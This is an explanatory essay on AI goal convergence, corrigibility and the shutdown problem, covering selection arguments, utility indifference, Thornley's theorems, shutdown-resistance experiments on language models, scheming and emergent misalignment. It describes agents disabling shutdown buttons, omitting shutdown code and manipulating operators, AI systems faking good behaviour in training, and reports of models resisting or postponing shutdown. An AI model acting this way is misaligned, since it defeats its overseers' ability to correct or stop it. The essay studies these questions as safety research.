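*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues for convergence without appealing to moral truths. It accepts that a machine could understand human morality perfectly and not adopt it, but denies that we should expect a self-improving machine to keep some crude goal it picked up in training. It argues that agents whose goals lead them to become more intelligent, keep their options open and understand more of the world will tend to outcompete other agents, because intelligence helps in nearly every environment, while a trait like a claw helps in only one kind. The essay concludes that if goals converge on a single end point, it is the growth of intelligence itself.

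The essay takes this idea from the British philosopher Nick Land. Land thinks that the usual instrumental goals, such as self-preservation, resources and greater intelligence, are the only ends that matter, and that every final goal nature has produced is an exaggerated instrumental one. *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a blog post that discusses Land's *Against Orthogonality*, gives the example of an economy in which accumulating resources becomes an end in itself and pushes other human values aside. A believer in orthogonality would say this confuses means with ends, but Land would not see it as a mistake.

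Land also changes the story of Gandhi and the murder pill. In his version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but might change his values in ways he could not foresee without taking it. Land argues that someone who refuses this pill puts something above thought, and undermines that choice by using thought to defend it. This does not follow, because Gandhi can consistently use thought to protect something else he cares about. He can reason that a pill with unpredictable effects on his values might lead him to kill people, and decide that the risk is too great.

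Land's version does expose a gap in the original story, where Gandhi knows exactly what the pill will do. A real agent may not be able to check in advance whether becoming more intelligent will preserve its goals. If cautious agents refuse such changes and reckless ones accept, the reckless ones may outcompete the cautious ones, whether or not accepting was sensible.

### What a narrow goal costs

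*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists what a paperclip maximizer would have to do in order to win:

- learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to defeat its rivals;
- keep a coherent idea of what a paperclip is while its whole picture of the world changes;
- continue to want paperclips for their own sake after learning that this goal is an accident of its training;
- resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive;
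- defend itself against rivals that pursue general power directly.

Some of these difficulties face every competitor, not just a machine that wants paperclips. Even a machine that values only intelligence has to learn physics and deal with rivals. The essay also doesn't explain why it should be hard to keep a goal after learning where it came from. As one commenter pointed out, people know that evolution gave them their values and still care about those values.

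A more specific disadvantage of wanting paperclips is the work of recognising them. People know what paperclips are well enough to buy them, but a machine competing for whole galaxies might have to keep translating between fundamental physics and a rough human idea about bent wire. The essay argues that it could lose to a rival that works directly with the physics. But "intelligence" is also a rough human idea. One standard measure of it depends heavily on the choice of programming language, so a machine that wanted to maximize intelligence would have to decide which measure it meant, and might have to decide again whenever its theories changed. The work of recognising paperclips also doesn't refute Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality, because a superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would have to do the same work.

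The essay *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* emphasizes the resources used to make paperclips. An AI that wasted nothing on paperclips would gradually become better at existing than the AIs that made them, and would replace those AIs. If this waste makes a paperclip maximizer's resources grow even 1% less than its rival's in each round of competition, then after 100 rounds it has 37% as much as a rival that started level, and after 1,000 rounds about 0.004% as much.

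However, the paperclip maximizer can delay making paperclips and put all its resources into research and growth until the competition is over, growing just as fast as a rival that values growth for its own sake. The April essay accepts that such a machine could do science and collect computing power "for now", but doubts that its motives would survive a long series of self-examinations, new theories and surprises. That doubt is reasonable, but it concerns how well minds preserve their goals, and the essay offers no evidence that a desire for intelligence would survive these changes better than a desire for paperclips.

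The two essays also differ on which goals competition favours. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* predicts agents that want only to go on existing, while the April essay predicts agents that want to become more intelligent. Competition rewards intelligence only when it helps an agent survive and spread. A machine that valued intelligence for its own sake might study pure mathematics when it should be building defences, which would waste resources just as making paperclips would. The argument against the paperclip maximizer therefore also applies to the agents the April essay predicts.

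### What readers of the April essay replied

Commenters most often complained that hardly anybody holds the view the essay attacks. One said the idea that every goal is equally likely to emerge from a competition is trivially false and not part of the orthogonality thesis. Another said the usual argument that alignment is hard centres on the difficulty of keeping a goal as one's picture of the world changes, so the essay's objection to its opponents was a view they already held.

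The author replied that people who stress how hard it is to preserve good goals seem to forget that difficulty when they imagine a paperclip maximizer. This is a fair objection to the paperclip example but a weaker argument against the danger, because a machine that loses its original goal may end up with another that is just as bad for us. In the same discussion, someone cited an informal poll from *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*. The poll is weak evidence that some people do hold the view the essay criticizes.

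The disagreement remains even when everyone is clear about definitions. The commenter who had accused the essay of inventing its opponents agreed that there is a significant risk of a superintelligence with a valueless goal. The essay says only that we should not *expect* one to keep such a goal. Someone who put the probability at, say, 20% could accept both statements.

The same commenter doubted that selection always determines what agents want. Competition needs time to work, and powerful agents can interfere with it. Farmers, for example, have bred sheep to suit their own preferences, and those sheep would do badly in the wild. People who build AI systems also select among them by choosing which ones to copy, but they may favour usefulness or obedience, and a love of intelligence could easily count against a system.

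Other readers suggested that the winners might not be very intelligent. Thinking takes energy, so competition works against intelligence that does not bring in enough extra energy to make up for what it uses. Suppose a simple space probe collects 2 units of energy a day and needs 1 unit to copy itself, while a cleverer probe collects 6 units a day but needs 10 for each copy. The simple probe makes two copies a day and the clever one makes three every five days, so simple probes soon outnumber clever ones. If the clever probe's intelligence let it use a new source that provided 60 units a day, it would make six copies a day and win.

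A commenter argued that intelligence has been an advantage so far because it has helped find new sources of energy. Once there are no more to find, the universe might fill with "locusts", probes just intelligent enough to spread and consume everything. Defenders of the essay pointed out that humans have capacities that ants lack, and that a fleet of simple probes might lose to an enemy with better strategy. A successful group might combine simple machines with very intelligent ones. Nobody knows which outcome is more likely, but if the result depends on how much energy is left to discover, competition does not favour intelligence in every environment.

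### A winner that ends the competition

An agent that wins early might stop selection. If a paperclip maximizer gains a decisive lead, disables every rival and prevents new ones from appearing, it no longer matters whether some other goal would have done better in a longer contest.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this the real crux and admits that it could happen. It argues that the winner would still need intelligence to manage a solar system, repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully predict. In the comments, the author compared such a winner to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their worlds for a time but still stagnated or fell apart.

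These tasks show that the winner has to be intelligent, but not that it has to value intelligence for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer would also make itself intelligent, because that would help it make paperclips. If it predicts a falling asteroid in order to keep making them, it survives, while a machine that fails to predict the asteroid does not. Selection can't favour a different goal, because the winner has removed the agents that had one.

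New rivals could still appear inside the machine, among its copies and components, as in Christiano's worry about processes that spread at the expense of the whole. The comparison with empires is most relevant here, since rivals often arose within them. But empires consisted of people, who had ambitions, died and had to be replaced. A machine might be able to copy itself exactly and check each copy for changes. Whether it could keep this up for billions of years is unknown, but even a century would be bad for people.

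### Evidence that would count against the selection argument

The April essay says what would change its author's mind. It would count against the argument if:

- increasingly capable models perfectly preserved their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world;
- self-modifying systems protected whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards a general interest in keeping their options open;
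- agents that optimize for intelligence regularly lost to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments;
- reflection did not tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs.

It adds that if a single agent locked in a crude goal before selection could act, the argument would be much less comforting, even if true in the long run.

The contest between agents is the most useful of these tests, because researchers could run versions of it in simulated environments. The test about training targets is too easy for the essay to pass, because hardly anyone expects models to preserve their literal training targets perfectly, and training may never give them those targets at all. Unstable goals would also support Taylor's obliqueness as much as Land's view. To favour Land's view over Taylor's, the goals would have to move towards intelligence. One sympathetic reader had trouble turning the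 essay's prediction into something definite enough to bet on.

The essay's own evidence about people has the same weakness. It points out that human beings began with simple drives for food, sex and status, and now build particle accelerators, study category theory and ruin their lives over chess. This shows that goals can end up far from their origins, but people's goals have developed in many directions, and their interest in food and sex remains strong. One commenter observed that physics students do not usually change their taste in art after learning quantum mechanics, although another replied that losing one's belief in God can change a great deal.

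Häggström offers a different explanation of why people revise their goals. In his view, we do not clearly know our final goals, if we have any, so we try out different ones until something seems to fit. If he is right, people revise their goals because they are confused about them, and a machine that could read its own goal directly might not do the same.

### Where a goal can come to rest

Häggström pictures a goal as a point moving through a space of possible goals, which makes these views easier to compare. The point is like a marble rolling over a landscape, where it can stop only in the hollows. The slopes around a hollow are its basin of attraction, the starting points from which the marble ends up there.

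| View | Where goals come to rest | What it means for people |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | Almost anywhere | The outcome depends on the goal the AI starts with |
| The middle case | In a limited number of places | Designers have to start the AI in the right basin |
| Moral convergence | At the true morality | Good, if that morality values human survival |
| Convergence by selection | At greater intelligence, or at bare survival | Probably bad, since people have no protected place |
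| Endless change | Nowhere | Any good outcome may be temporary |

Some views do not fit into one row. Häggström notes that the true morality might leave some choices open, in which case moral machines could end up with slightly different goals. "Greater intelligence" may not be a single goal either. One commenter observed that there are endlessly many kinds of mathematics to explore and many ways for a mind to grow. Two machines that both valued intelligence could fill the universe with quite different things, and perhaps fight over which things to fill it with.

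The picture of the rolling marble also hides a difference between the two routes to convergence. It fits the moral route, where a single agent learns something and changes its mind. Selection can work without any agent changing its mind. A paperclip maximizer might want paperclips until a rival destroys it, and the typical goal then shifts among the agents that remain. The April essay relies on both processes, arguing that reflection unsettles crude goals and that competition eliminates the agents that hold them. Evidence for one process is not evidence for the other. If competition is the only cause of convergence, then preventing competition would be enough to keep goals as they are.

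The April essay doesn't claim that the goals it expects capable minds to converge on would be good for people. When a reader warned that a self-aware AI would come to value itself above us, the author agreed that peaceful coexistence was unlikely. The essay's consolation is that a universe without people at its centre might still contain understanding and beauty. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive has little reason to prefer that future to one full of paperclips.

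How fast an AI's goals change matters, as well as where they end up. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A skilful person can keep the pencil up for a long time, but eventually a slight disturbance will knock it over, and it won't stand back up by itself. If an AI lost its original goal within a year, its designers could achieve very little by choosing a good one, but if that took a million years, their choice would matter for longer than our species has existed.

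## Whether a highly capable agent can also accept correction

Designers who fear that an AI's goals will drift, or that they gave it the wrong goals, will want to be able to switch it off or retrain it. Corrigibility is the disposition to accept such correction from the people responsible for a system. It is the best-developed example of a trait that may be hard to combine with skill at pursuing goals.

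*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) brought the idea into the research literature. By its definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves the programmers' control when it modifies itself or builds other agents. Most of the paper deals with the crudest kind of correction, a shutdown button.

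### Paying an agent to shut down

Suppose an agent gets 100 units of utility if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. It thinks there is a 20% chance that its operators will press its shutdown button, and it can disable the button, which would reduce its utility by 1. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. If it disables the button, it gets 100 − 1 = 99. So it disables the button, although it has no fear of death and no hostility to its operators.

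The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down. If shutting down also earns 100, the agent expects 100 when it leaves the button alone and 99 when it disables the button, so it no longer gains by interfering.

The compensation has to be about right, though. Suppose the agent could also press the button itself, at a loss of 1. If the compensation is below 95, the agent still does better by disabling the button, and if it is above 101.25, the agent does better by pressing it. When disabling or pressing the button means a loss of only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 99.5 and about 100.1. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both failures. They consider the overcompensated agent potentially very dangerous, because if it could not reach the button, it might deliberately cause harm to make its operators press it.

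An agent's prospects also change. If it wins a lottery and now expects 1,000 from running, a payment of 100 is too small again. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator and an AI that was somehow indifferent to the threat. Soares and colleagues examine a version of his idea in which the payment adjusts itself. The agent's utility is U_N, its ordinary goal, if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, its utility is U_S, which rewards shutting down, plus a correction that depends on the agent's earlier action a:

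f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

E stands for expected value. The correction adds what the agent would have expected from running and subtracts what it expects from shutting down, so both cases are always worth the same to the agent. In the example, the correction is 100 − 0 = 100, and it rises to 1,000 after the lottery win. The paper proves that such an agent shuts down when it observes a press, and will not give up any of its ordinary goal just to change the probability of a press.

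### What the payment does not buy

The same indifference stops the agent from looking after the button. If the button will break unless the agent gives up 1 to repair it, the agent ends up with 99 if it makes the repair and 100 if it doesn't, so it lets the button break. It would do the same if the repair took only 0.01.

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that responds to the shutdown button takes slightly longer to write, so the agent expects a utility of 99 if it includes the shutdown code and 100 if it doesn't. If the machines fail to stop after the button is pressed, U_S is −1,000,000, but the correction becomes 100 + 1,000,000, which brings the agent's total back to 100. The safe software would give it only 99, so it leaves out the shutdown code. The paper proves that the agent will do this no matter how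 little time this saves or how terrible the result of a failed shutdown.

The agent also has a reason to manage the news by arranging for the button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, its expected value is 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10. The correction then makes tails worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. A more powerful agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in every case but the best.

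Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. They find the neglect of the button harder to fix, because the method depends on compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown. Ordering an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else could make it waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. The formula falls short of the goal described in Arbital's *Utility indifference*, which is an AI that wants to preserve the button, even if it can modify itself, but doesn't want to press it or stop anyone else from pressing it.

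### Thornley's three theorems

These failures might have been limited to a few formulas. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) asks which features of an agent's preferences cause them. His agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed. These actions affect only the probability of a press, and the agent shuts down immediately if the button is pressed.

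A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, and a lottery assigns probabilities to trajectories. An agent "weakly prefers" X to Y if it prefers X or is indifferent between them. Each theorem applies to agents that meet all its conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | If the agent weakly prefers X to Y in one set of options, it does so in every set | First, Second, Third |
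| Transitivity | If it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z | First, Second, Third |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action and in each possible state, and uses this to work out which lottery each action gives | First |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in what it chose when it could influence the button | First |
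| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | It is indifferent between lotteries that differ only in how they divide probability among parts it is indifferent between | First |
| Better Chances | For any probabilities p > q, it prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers pX + (1 − p)Y to qX + (1 − q)Y | First |
| Completeness | For all X and Y, it weakly prefers X to Y, or Y to X, or both | Second, Third |
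| Pareto Indifference | It is indifferent between trajectories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown | Third |
| Patience | It would give up e units of utility at an earlier step to gain ke at a later one, and would refuse to gain e earlier at the cost of le later | Third |

Under the First Theorem, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause a press. An agent with no preference between the two outcomes could still leave the button alone.

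The Second Theorem limits how often an agent can lack a preference between a short trajectory and a long one. If the agent has no preference between X and Y, then it prefers anything better than X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X. The same holds with X and Y exchanged. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory, and prefers more facts to fewer within each length. This gives 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them, so in at least 30 it cares whether someone presses the button.

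The Third Theorem covers agents that sacrifice utility to interfere with the shutdown button. Suppose a trajectory gives the agent utility i at an earlier step and j at a later one, and pressing the button at the later step would shut the agent down. Whenever Patience holds, the agent will give up e at the earlier step either to avoid a shutdown or to bring one about. It would either accept i − e at the earlier step to keep running and get j + ke at the later one, or turn down i + e at the earlier step, followed by j − le at the later one, to be shut down. On Thornley's assumptions, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first will give up those 50 facts to put off a shutdown. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

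Thornley considers, for each condition, whether designers could keep a useful agent safe by training it to violate that condition. He finds none for which the answer is clearly yes. One natural approach is to train the agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button, but it might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, or its dislike might be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

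The theorems show that certain conditions conflict with leaving the button alone, but not that every capable agent must meet those conditions. A capable agent that leaves the button alone is possible in a small world where designers could list every way of interfering. They could take the planner that accepts any goal and give it a utility function that heavily penalizes everything on the list. In the real world, it is difficult to define interference, or to train an agent to avoid it, without leaving gaps that a clever agent could find.

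### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's own proposal drops Completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can have a gap between two options, meaning that it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. An agent that is indifferent between discovering 3 facts in a short trajectory and 3 in a long one will prefer the long one if a fourth fact is added to it, but an agent with a gap between them will still have no preference. The fact-finder could then prefer more facts to fewer within each length and still have no preference in any of the 36 pairs. It would be like a committee with one member for each possible time of shutdown, where each member cares only about what happens if shutdown comes at that time.

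Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes how Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues have tried to train such agents. They aim for agents with "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. They trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where an agent could lengthen its run by moving onto a button. They measured each agent's neutrality as −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l), where L is the length of the run. With two possible lengths, the maximum is 1, which an agent reaches by choosing each half the time. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins the agent collected with the most it could have expected in a run of the same length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

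Thorstad objects that this imposes a "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100. An ordinary agent takes the 100, while a fully neutral one averages 50.5. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the score never compares runs of different lengths. Thorstad adds that the number of lost coins can grow without limit, and that Cullen and colleagues recognize that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. With two lengths, the agent can lose at most half of the coins it could have earned, but with ten lengths, only one of them profitable, it could lose nearly nine-tenths.

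This is a serious drawback if the agent has to keep itself running, for example by recharging its battery during a long job. It matters less if people decide how long the agent runs, since they can leave it on when it is doing well. POST also doesn't cover some kinds of correction. An agent that satisfies POST could still prefer the run without retraining when two runs are equally long, so its operators might have to shut it down before retraining it.

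Like Thornley's work, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) looks to incomplete preferences, and it argues that safety requires them. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a person, and requires that some alternative always be better for the machine than blocking a shutdown the person wants.

### Does correction run against the grain?

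Yudkowsky and Soares hold that corrigibility tends to conflict with pursuing a goal. In their 2015 paper, they start from the view that almost any rational agent has an instrumental reason to preserve its goals, and so to resist people who want to change them. Arbital's *Shutdown problem* argues that even a machine that only has to bring someone coffee has a reason to resist being shut down, since it can't bring the coffee once it is off.

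On this view, adding penalties for bad behaviour is a poor solution. If an agent gains by deceiving its programmers but loses points for whatever its code defines as deception, it has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the definition misses. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They want an agent that has no reason to look for such loopholes.

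Thorstad replies that an agent may have many final goals. Staying switched on might help with one of them, such as making coffee, and conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. Whether the agent resists shutdown depends on how much weight each goal has, which we can't learn from the general argument. He also thinks Thornley's First Theorem overlooks what an agent learns from a request to shut down. For example, his dog prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it, but drops it when told to.

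The button example can show how a request might work as evidence. Suppose the agent expects a value of 100 from running and 0 from shutting down. Its operators then urgently ask it to stop, and it concludes that continuing has a 20% chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000. Running is now worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, so the agent prefers to shut down, even without an extra reward for doing so.

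This is probably the best reply, but it works only if the agent counts harm to people as a loss. A paperclip maximizer that received the same request would learn that its operators were alarmed but would have no reason to care. Soares and colleagues also warned that uncertainty about goals is not enough to make an agent accept correction. They imagine an agent that knows it should maximize people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. If they are right, how easily an agent accepts correction depends on its final goal, and agents are least likely to accept correction when they most need it.

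Thorstad grants that it may be hard to make an AI that always does what we want. But he thinks it is a much stronger claim that an AI would cause a catastrophe after people have emphatically told it to stop, and he says that defenders of the shutdown argument have not justified the step from the first claim to the second.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the agent's final goal, so that pursuing its goal favours switching off. An agent that escaped its operators' control would then shut down instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues' worry about rewarding an agent too highly for shutdown applies here, since an agent that wanted to shut down might threaten people to make them shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson answer that an agent with access to its own off-button would simply press it. This addresses the threat, but designers must still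 get useful work out of the agent before it reaches the button.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research tested whether existing models would let a shutdown go ahead. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which each model requested one at a time. Partway through, the model learned that its next request would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

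The researchers had told the models to finish the problems but had not initially told them to prioritize the shutdown. When they added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the instruction said the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when the instruction said the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

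Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. Thorstad reports that when the team also explained how to comply, resistance disappeared in the three models it tested, and stayed at zero even when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them. This is good evidence against a strong wish to survive, but weaker evidence against the reasoning Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The agent in the button example has no wish to survive and disables its button to finish its task, and the models may have resisted for the same reason.

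*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Thornley co-authored, removes some of the ambiguity. The researchers inserted a shutdown request into records of coding work and gave the model a tool to check whether the request came from the authorized operator. They tested seven models on 50 items from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations). With six kinds of request at ten points in each record, this made 63,000 tests.

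Models failed to comply most often on Terminal-Bench 2, in 3.6% of tests. The rate was 1.4% for SWE-chat and 0.8% for SWE-bench Verified. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In another set, they hid unauthorized shutdown requests in the files and data that a model read during its task, where the right response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

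| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for an unauthorized request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

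Without a signature check, the models that stopped most readily when their operators asked also tended to stop when anyone else asked. Accepting correction therefore takes some skill, since an agent has to work out whose correction to accept. A model that obeyed every request would be easy for an attacker to switch off.

Doubt about the sender does not explain every failure, since 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its finished work was "unsubmitted". Across the three collections, between 12% and 26% of non-compliant responses explicitly put the task first. Some failures look accidental, however. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

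Biyani and colleagues point out that a model would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown. Their tests also cover only goals given in the model's instructions, not any it may have acquired in training. So the low rates are an encouraging sign that models obey a clear order, but they provide little evidence about the agents in Thornley's theorems, which act before the order comes.

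### "Pick two"

According to a broader conjecture, an AI that excels at any two of generality, agency and alignment must compromise on the third. Its supporters point to chatbots that know a great deal but only answer questions, and to self-driving cars that act on their own but only on the road. They say a system that was both general and able to act on its own would be hard to align.

The conjecture is more an assertion than an argument. The examples fit it, but they would also fit if engineers had not yet learned how to combine the three, and nobody has derived the trade-off from premises as explicit as Thornley's. The chatbot example is also out of date, because developers now run the same kind of language model as an agent that writes and executes code. The conjecture's proponents accept that new alignment methods might overcome the trade-off, so they do not claim that the combination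 is impossible.

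## Which combinations training can reach

Thornley's theorems don't rule out a capable agent that accepts shutdown, but that is little help to developers if gradient descent keeps producing a different kind of agent. Several motives could produce the behaviour developers reward, so whether they can get the agent they want depends on which of those motives training tends to instil.

### Motives that earn the same reward

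In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the behavioral selection model. It describes an AI as a mixture of "cognitive patterns", computations inside the network that influence the AI's behaviour, such as a desire to help users. Training gives a pattern more influence over later behaviour if it leads to highly rewarded behaviour, and less if it leads to poorly rewarded behaviour. Since the reward depends only on behaviour, two motives that lead to the same behaviour during training are reinforced equally.

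Very different motives can pass this test. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs will fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes several kinds of motive. Suppose developers reward an agent for collecting gold coins in a video game where the coin is always at the right end of the level.

| What the agent wants | Why it collects coins in training | What it does when circumstances change |
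|---|---|---|
| Coins | It wants them | Looks for the coin wherever it is |
| To reach the right-hand end | The coin is always there | Runs past a coin that lies elsewhere |
| Reward | Coins bring reward | Tampers with the score if that brings more reward |
| Paperclips | With a low reward, training would change its goal | Makes paperclips once it is safe to do so |

Carlsmith calls an agent like the paperclip-lover a schemer, because it behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power and get something else later. He thinks real models will plausibly mix several of these motives.

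In a toy calculation with invented numbers, selection shifts influence between an AI's desires only when they earn different rewards. Suppose a desire to help users starts with 60% of the influence over the AI's behaviour, a desire for reward has 30%, and a desire for paperclips, together with a plan to play along, has 10%. If all three earn the same reward, these shares stay the same however long training lasts. Now suppose some of the tests that score the AI's work are faulty, so exploiting the faults earns slightly more reward. The desires for reward and paperclips both lead the AI to exploit them, so the influence of each grows by 1% relative to the desire to help in every round. After 500 rounds, the desire to help has only 1% of the influence, the desire for reward has 74% and the desire for paperclips has 25%.

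The faulty tests broke the tie between helpfulness and its rivals but left the rivals in their original ratio of three to one, so something other than reward has to separate them. One candidate is what the network learned earlier, since a model trained on a great deal of human writing can express some motives much more easily than others. Another is the computation a motive requires. A schemer has to work out that it is in training and what will happen if it scores badly, so a limit on thinking time might make scheming less likely. Mallen and Shlegeris treat such influences as a prior, a set of starting weights that training then multiplies. Their model predicts that training tends to select against any motive that regularly gives up reward, but choosing among the remaining motives requires the prior.

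### Are the goals of capable systems close to random?

Some writers on AI risk argue that this prior hardly favours anything, so that the final goals of a very capable system will be nearly random. They start with an AI that already has some long-term goal and understands that it is in training:

1. If the AI earns a low reward, training will change it, and it will probably not get what it wants.
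2. It therefore tries to earn as much reward as it can, whatever it wants.
3. A different goal would lead to the same behaviour and the same reward, so gradient descent does not push the AI towards any particular goal.
4. Training keeps making the AI more capable, but chance determines its final goal.

If this is right, training could produce almost any goal by luck, but developers could not choose which one. That would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to build the kind scientist. But it would not support the extra-strong thesis, because training would rule out almost no combinations.

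The last step doesn't follow from the others. If training puts no pressure on a goal, the AI keeps the goal it acquired earlier, when it was not clever enough to pretend to have a different one and its reward still depended on its actual goal. Defenders of the argument reply that later training may rebuild the network so thoroughly that the old goal is lost. That may be true, but the new goal will then depend on what the rebuilding favours, and the argument gives no reason to think that it favours all goals equally.

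People often fill this gap with a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 post, gives the example that a superintelligent AI will end up somewhere in a vast space of possible goals, only a tiny part of which is compatible with human survival. Carlsmith discusses a similar argument for expecting scheming, in which a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so there are "more" schemers for training to find.

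Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, parody the counting argument with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A rule that gets all 992 examples right could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 pairs, so there are 19,999^99,999,008 such rules, and only one of them is addition. The argument therefore predicts that the network will fail on new pairs, but the network generalizes to them.

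Networks can represent the bad rules. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on anything else. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but arrived at one that was right 98.5% of the time. Belrose and Pope conclude that we cannot infer what training will produce by counting the possibilities, and they put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

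Several readers replied that a sensible count gives more weight to what networks learn easily. Addition is a simple rule, so it gets a large weight, and the parody fails. One of them added that a weighted count can still favour schemers, because a design that leaves its goal blank, to be filled by whatever happens to be there, is simpler than one that specifies helpfulness. Another reader answered that if the weights determine the result, counting adds nothing. He pointed to a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues on a game like the one in the table above. Their agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this. Countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new data.

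The coin experiment is encouraging about agents that misunderstand what developers want, but it is less relevant to schemers, which would go to the coin wherever the developers put it. The addition parody has the same limit, because a network that has learned the wrong rule fails on new sums, while a schemer passes new tests of the same kind. Belrose and Pope are right that the number of bad goals is not evidence of what training will produce. But refuting one argument for scheming does not show that scheming is very unlikely. Their figure of 0.1% also depends on claims about which behaviours networks learn easily, and those claims need to be tested experimentally.

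### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues ran one such experiment, with a result that few people expected. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. When they asked the model about other things, it praised Nazis, lied about matters of fact and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

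*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers only about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected because they showed interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

The study's control models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so further training on code does not by itself explain the misalignment. A second group, trained on the same kind of insecure code but with users explicitly requesting it for educational purposes, did not become broadly misaligned either. A third group, trained to comply with harmful requests, complied with them much more readily than the insecure-code models but gave fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

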